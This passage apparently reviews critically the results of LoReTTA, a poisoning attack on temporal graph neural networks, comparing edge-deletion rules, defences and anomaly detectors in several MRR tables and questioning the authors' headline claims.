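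The clean scores that Pal and colleagues report for Wikipedia, MOOC and UCI match those of Lee and colleagues down to the standard deviations, which suggests that Pal and colleagues copied them instead of running the clean models again. These scores should be treated with caution because the attacked models may have run under different conditions from the clean ones. TGN scored 55.4% when Lee and colleagues added 30% more edges at random to all of MOOC, but 31.9% when Pal and colleagues added them only to the training data. Training on poisoned data and testing on clean data could explain the larger drop, but so could a difference in set-up.

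On Enron, randomly deleting 30% of the training edges without adding any raised TGN's score from 27.9% to 41.0%. Pal and colleagues do not explain the increase, and it is another reason to compare the rules with each other instead of with the clean model.

Their headline figure, an average degradation of 29.47% across four datasets and four models, also seems narrower than described. It equals the average of four strong results against TGN alone. Three of these are drops in percentage points (42.0 on MOOC, 28.8 on UCI and 15.6 on Enron), but the fourth, 31.5% on Wikipedia, matches a relative drop from 80.5% to 55.2%.

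### No rule wins everywhere

The table gives the MRR in percent after LoReTTA, averaged over five runs.

| Rule | Wikipedia, TGN | Wikipedia, JODIE | MOOC, TGN | MOOC, JODIE | Enron, TGN | Enron, JODIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 80.5 | 63.2 | 61.8 | 37.4 | 27.9 | 22.0 |
| Random | 62.1 | 24.2 | 29.1 | 12.4 | 27.5 | 25.1 |
| Degree | 66.2 | 31.4 | 20.1 | 11.5 | 12.3 | 9.6 |
| Preference | 65.3 | 27.9 | 25.7 | 12.3 | 14.3 | 10.1 |
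| PageRank | 66.5 | 30.7 | 19.8 | 12.0 | 13.4 | 10.8 |
| Jaccard | – | – | – | – | 19.3 | 16.4 |
| TER | 67.5 | 33.9 | 30.7 | 14.4 | 19.0 | 17.0 |
| TPR-cosine | 54.1 | 28.2 | 23.3 | 11.8 | 20.3 | 17.0 |
| TPR-Jaccard | 55.2 | 28.7 | 22.9 | 10.9 | 18.3 | 15.6 |
| TPR-JS | 66.2 | 34.2 | 32.9 | 15.9 | 16.6 | 15.1 |
| TPR-KL | 66.2 | 35.6 | 32.6 | 15.1 | 16.7 | 15.1 |
| TPR-Euclidean | 68.6 | 40.8 | 33.2 | 16.9 | 21.6 | 18.2 |

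The other rules did about as well as TPR-Euclidean. Against TGN, TPR-Wasserstein reached 67.7% on Wikipedia, 33.6% on MOOC and 21.7% on Enron.

Degree was the best rule on Enron and did far better than random deletion, which left JODIE with a higher score than the clean model. On Wikipedia, random deletion did more damage than degree, by 4 points with TGN and 7 points with JODIE. DySAT scored 48.1% after random deletion and 51.8% after deletion by degree. These gaps are larger than the variation between runs, which was usually one or two points. On UCI, random deletion and degree were almost equal against TGN, at 17.4% and 17.5%.

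Pal and colleagues write that cosine and Jaccard consistently outperform the other ways of comparing temporal PageRank scores. This holds on Wikipedia and MOOC, but on Enron, KL and JS did more damage than cosine with both models in the table. Degree and PageRank, which ignore the order of events within the accumulated graph, did more damage on Enron than any of the time-aware rules.

Jeon, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Vulnerabilities in Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Strategic High-Impact Assaults*, found the same contrast with a different attack, which deletes and adds edges at selected nodes. With TGN on Wikipedia, selecting nodes at random lowered the MRR to 55.9%, while selecting them by degree lowered it only to 63.4%. On MOOC, selecting by degree did more damage, lowering the MRR to 42.2%, compared with 46.7% for random selection.

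They attribute the weakness of degree on Wikipedia to old hubs that have stopped gaining importance. Their own score therefore gives the most weight to a node's recent growth in degree,

[d(t) − d(t − Δt)]/Δt,

and adds betweenness and the number of links within the node's community. A page with 1,000 old edits and none this week has no growth, while a new page with 20 edits this week ranks highly. The combined score beat degree on four of five datasets, but on LastFM, a graph of music listeners, degree alone did more damage (16.2% against 18.6%). TIDGA, a 2026 attack by Budi and Amagasa (2026), also weights changes by their importance in time.

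### Which part of the attack does the damage?

Pal and colleagues gave the attacker only part of the training data, and the results support the view that many hub edges on Wikipedia are redundant. Limiting the data also reduced the set of edges the attacker deleted. The degree rule lowered TGN's MRR to 60.8% when the attacker had 20% of the data, but only to 67.1% when it had 80%. Under random deletion, MRR stayed at about 63% throughout.

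Redundancy cannot explain why deleting high-degree edges works so well on Enron, where employees average more than 1,300 email events each. The false edges added at hubs may cause much of the damage there. Deleting the same high-degree edges with and without replacing them would test this. Pal and colleagues ran versions without replacement, but in those they deleted the lowest-scoring edges instead of the highest, so only random deletion can be compared directly with and without replacement.

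| Graph and model | Random deletion only | Random deletion and replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, JODIE | 40.1 | 24.2 |
| Wikipedia, DySAT | 41.6 | 48.1 |
| UCI, TGN | 21.8 | 17.4 |
| Enron, TGN | 41.0 | 27.5 |
| Enron, JODIE | 39.2 | 25.1 |

Replacement made the attack stronger in four of these five cases and weaker in the fifth, against DySAT on Wikipedia. Pal and colleagues suggest that false edges between unrelated topics can help a model generalise across Wikipedia's separate communities. That would fit the DySAT result but not the JODIE result.

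On Wikipedia, deleting edges between the lowest-degree nodes instead, without replacing them, lowered TGN's MRR to 50.5%, further than any LoReTTA rule did. This could mean that edges of rarely active users and pages carry more information, or that replacement weakens the attack on TGN as it does on DySAT.

### How far the results apply to static graphs

These results are of little use for choosing which edges to add to a citation graph. Edge attacks on a GCN favour low-degree nodes because of how the GCN averages over neighbours. TGN, TGAT and DySAT learn how much weight to give each neighbour, and in Lee and colleagues' settings they draw at most ten past neighbours per step. They therefore do not average over all the contacts of a node that has had 1,000, and JODIE does not average over neighbours at all.

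Lee and colleagues found that linking low-degree nodes has some effect on dynamic graphs. Their adaptation of Structack lowered the MRR by 16.3% on average, compared with 14.7% for random edges and 18.9% for T-SPEAR. Structack's advantage over random edges is small, even though all three attacks changed 30% of the edges, six times the usual budget in tests on Cora.

The deletion results are even harder to transfer, since attacks on an undefended GCN rarely remove edges. A link-prediction model also uses each training edge as an example of what to predict, so deleting an edge removes a training example as well as part of the graph. The temporal scores depend on the order of events, so they have no equivalent on a graph without timestamps.

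### Defences and anomaly detectors

Pal and colleagues tested LoReTTA against TGN with several defences. The SVD defence is a version of SVD-GCN that weights the training edges, and the cosine filter is a version of GNNGuard that compares node representations. T-SHIELD, which Lee and colleagues designed for dynamic graphs, removes edges that the model scores as unlikely and discourages sudden changes in a node's representation. The table gives the MRR in percent.

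| Graph | Deletion rule | No defence | SVD | Cosine filter | T-SHIELD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Degree | 66.2 | 41.0 | 27.6 | 10.3 |
| Wikipedia | TPR-cosine | 54.1 | 46.0 | 17.9 | 9.6 |
| UCI | Degree | 17.5 | 34.0 | 8.1 | 6.0 |
| UCI | TPR-cosine | 15.4 | 34.3 | 7.6 | 6.1 |

SVD roughly doubled the score on UCI, but every other defence made the model worse. With T-SHIELD on UCI, TGN did little better than guessing. Pal and colleagues found that only about 30% of the edges the filters removed were false. If 30% of the training edges are false, a filter that removed edges at random would do about as well.

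Lee and colleagues' T-SHIELD, by contrast, raised TGN's MRR on Wikipedia from 60.0% to 76.1% under the T-SPEAR attack. LoReTTA's false edges may be harder to recognise, and a filter cannot restore deleted edges. But Pal and colleagues compare the defended models only with an undefended model on a clean graph. Without the defended models' scores on a clean graph, it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the attack and how much from a badly tuned filter.

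They also tested four anomaly detectors, MIDAS, F-FADE, AnoEdge-L and AnoEdge-G, which look for unusual edges in a stream of events. No detector had both a precision (the share of flagged edges that are false) and a recall (the share of false edges that are flagged) above 0.7. Pal and colleagues therefore call the attack practically undetectable, which is too strong. On Wikipedia, F-FADE had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.15 to 0.30 against all five rules tested, so a defender could have removed up to 30% of the false edges with almost no loss of true ones. On UCI, AnoEdge-G found 84% of the false edges from the TPR-Jaccard attack, with a precision of 0.65.

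A real defender might do worse than these figures suggest. Pal and colleagues set each detector's threshold by balancing missed false edges against false alarms, and this requires knowing which edges are false.
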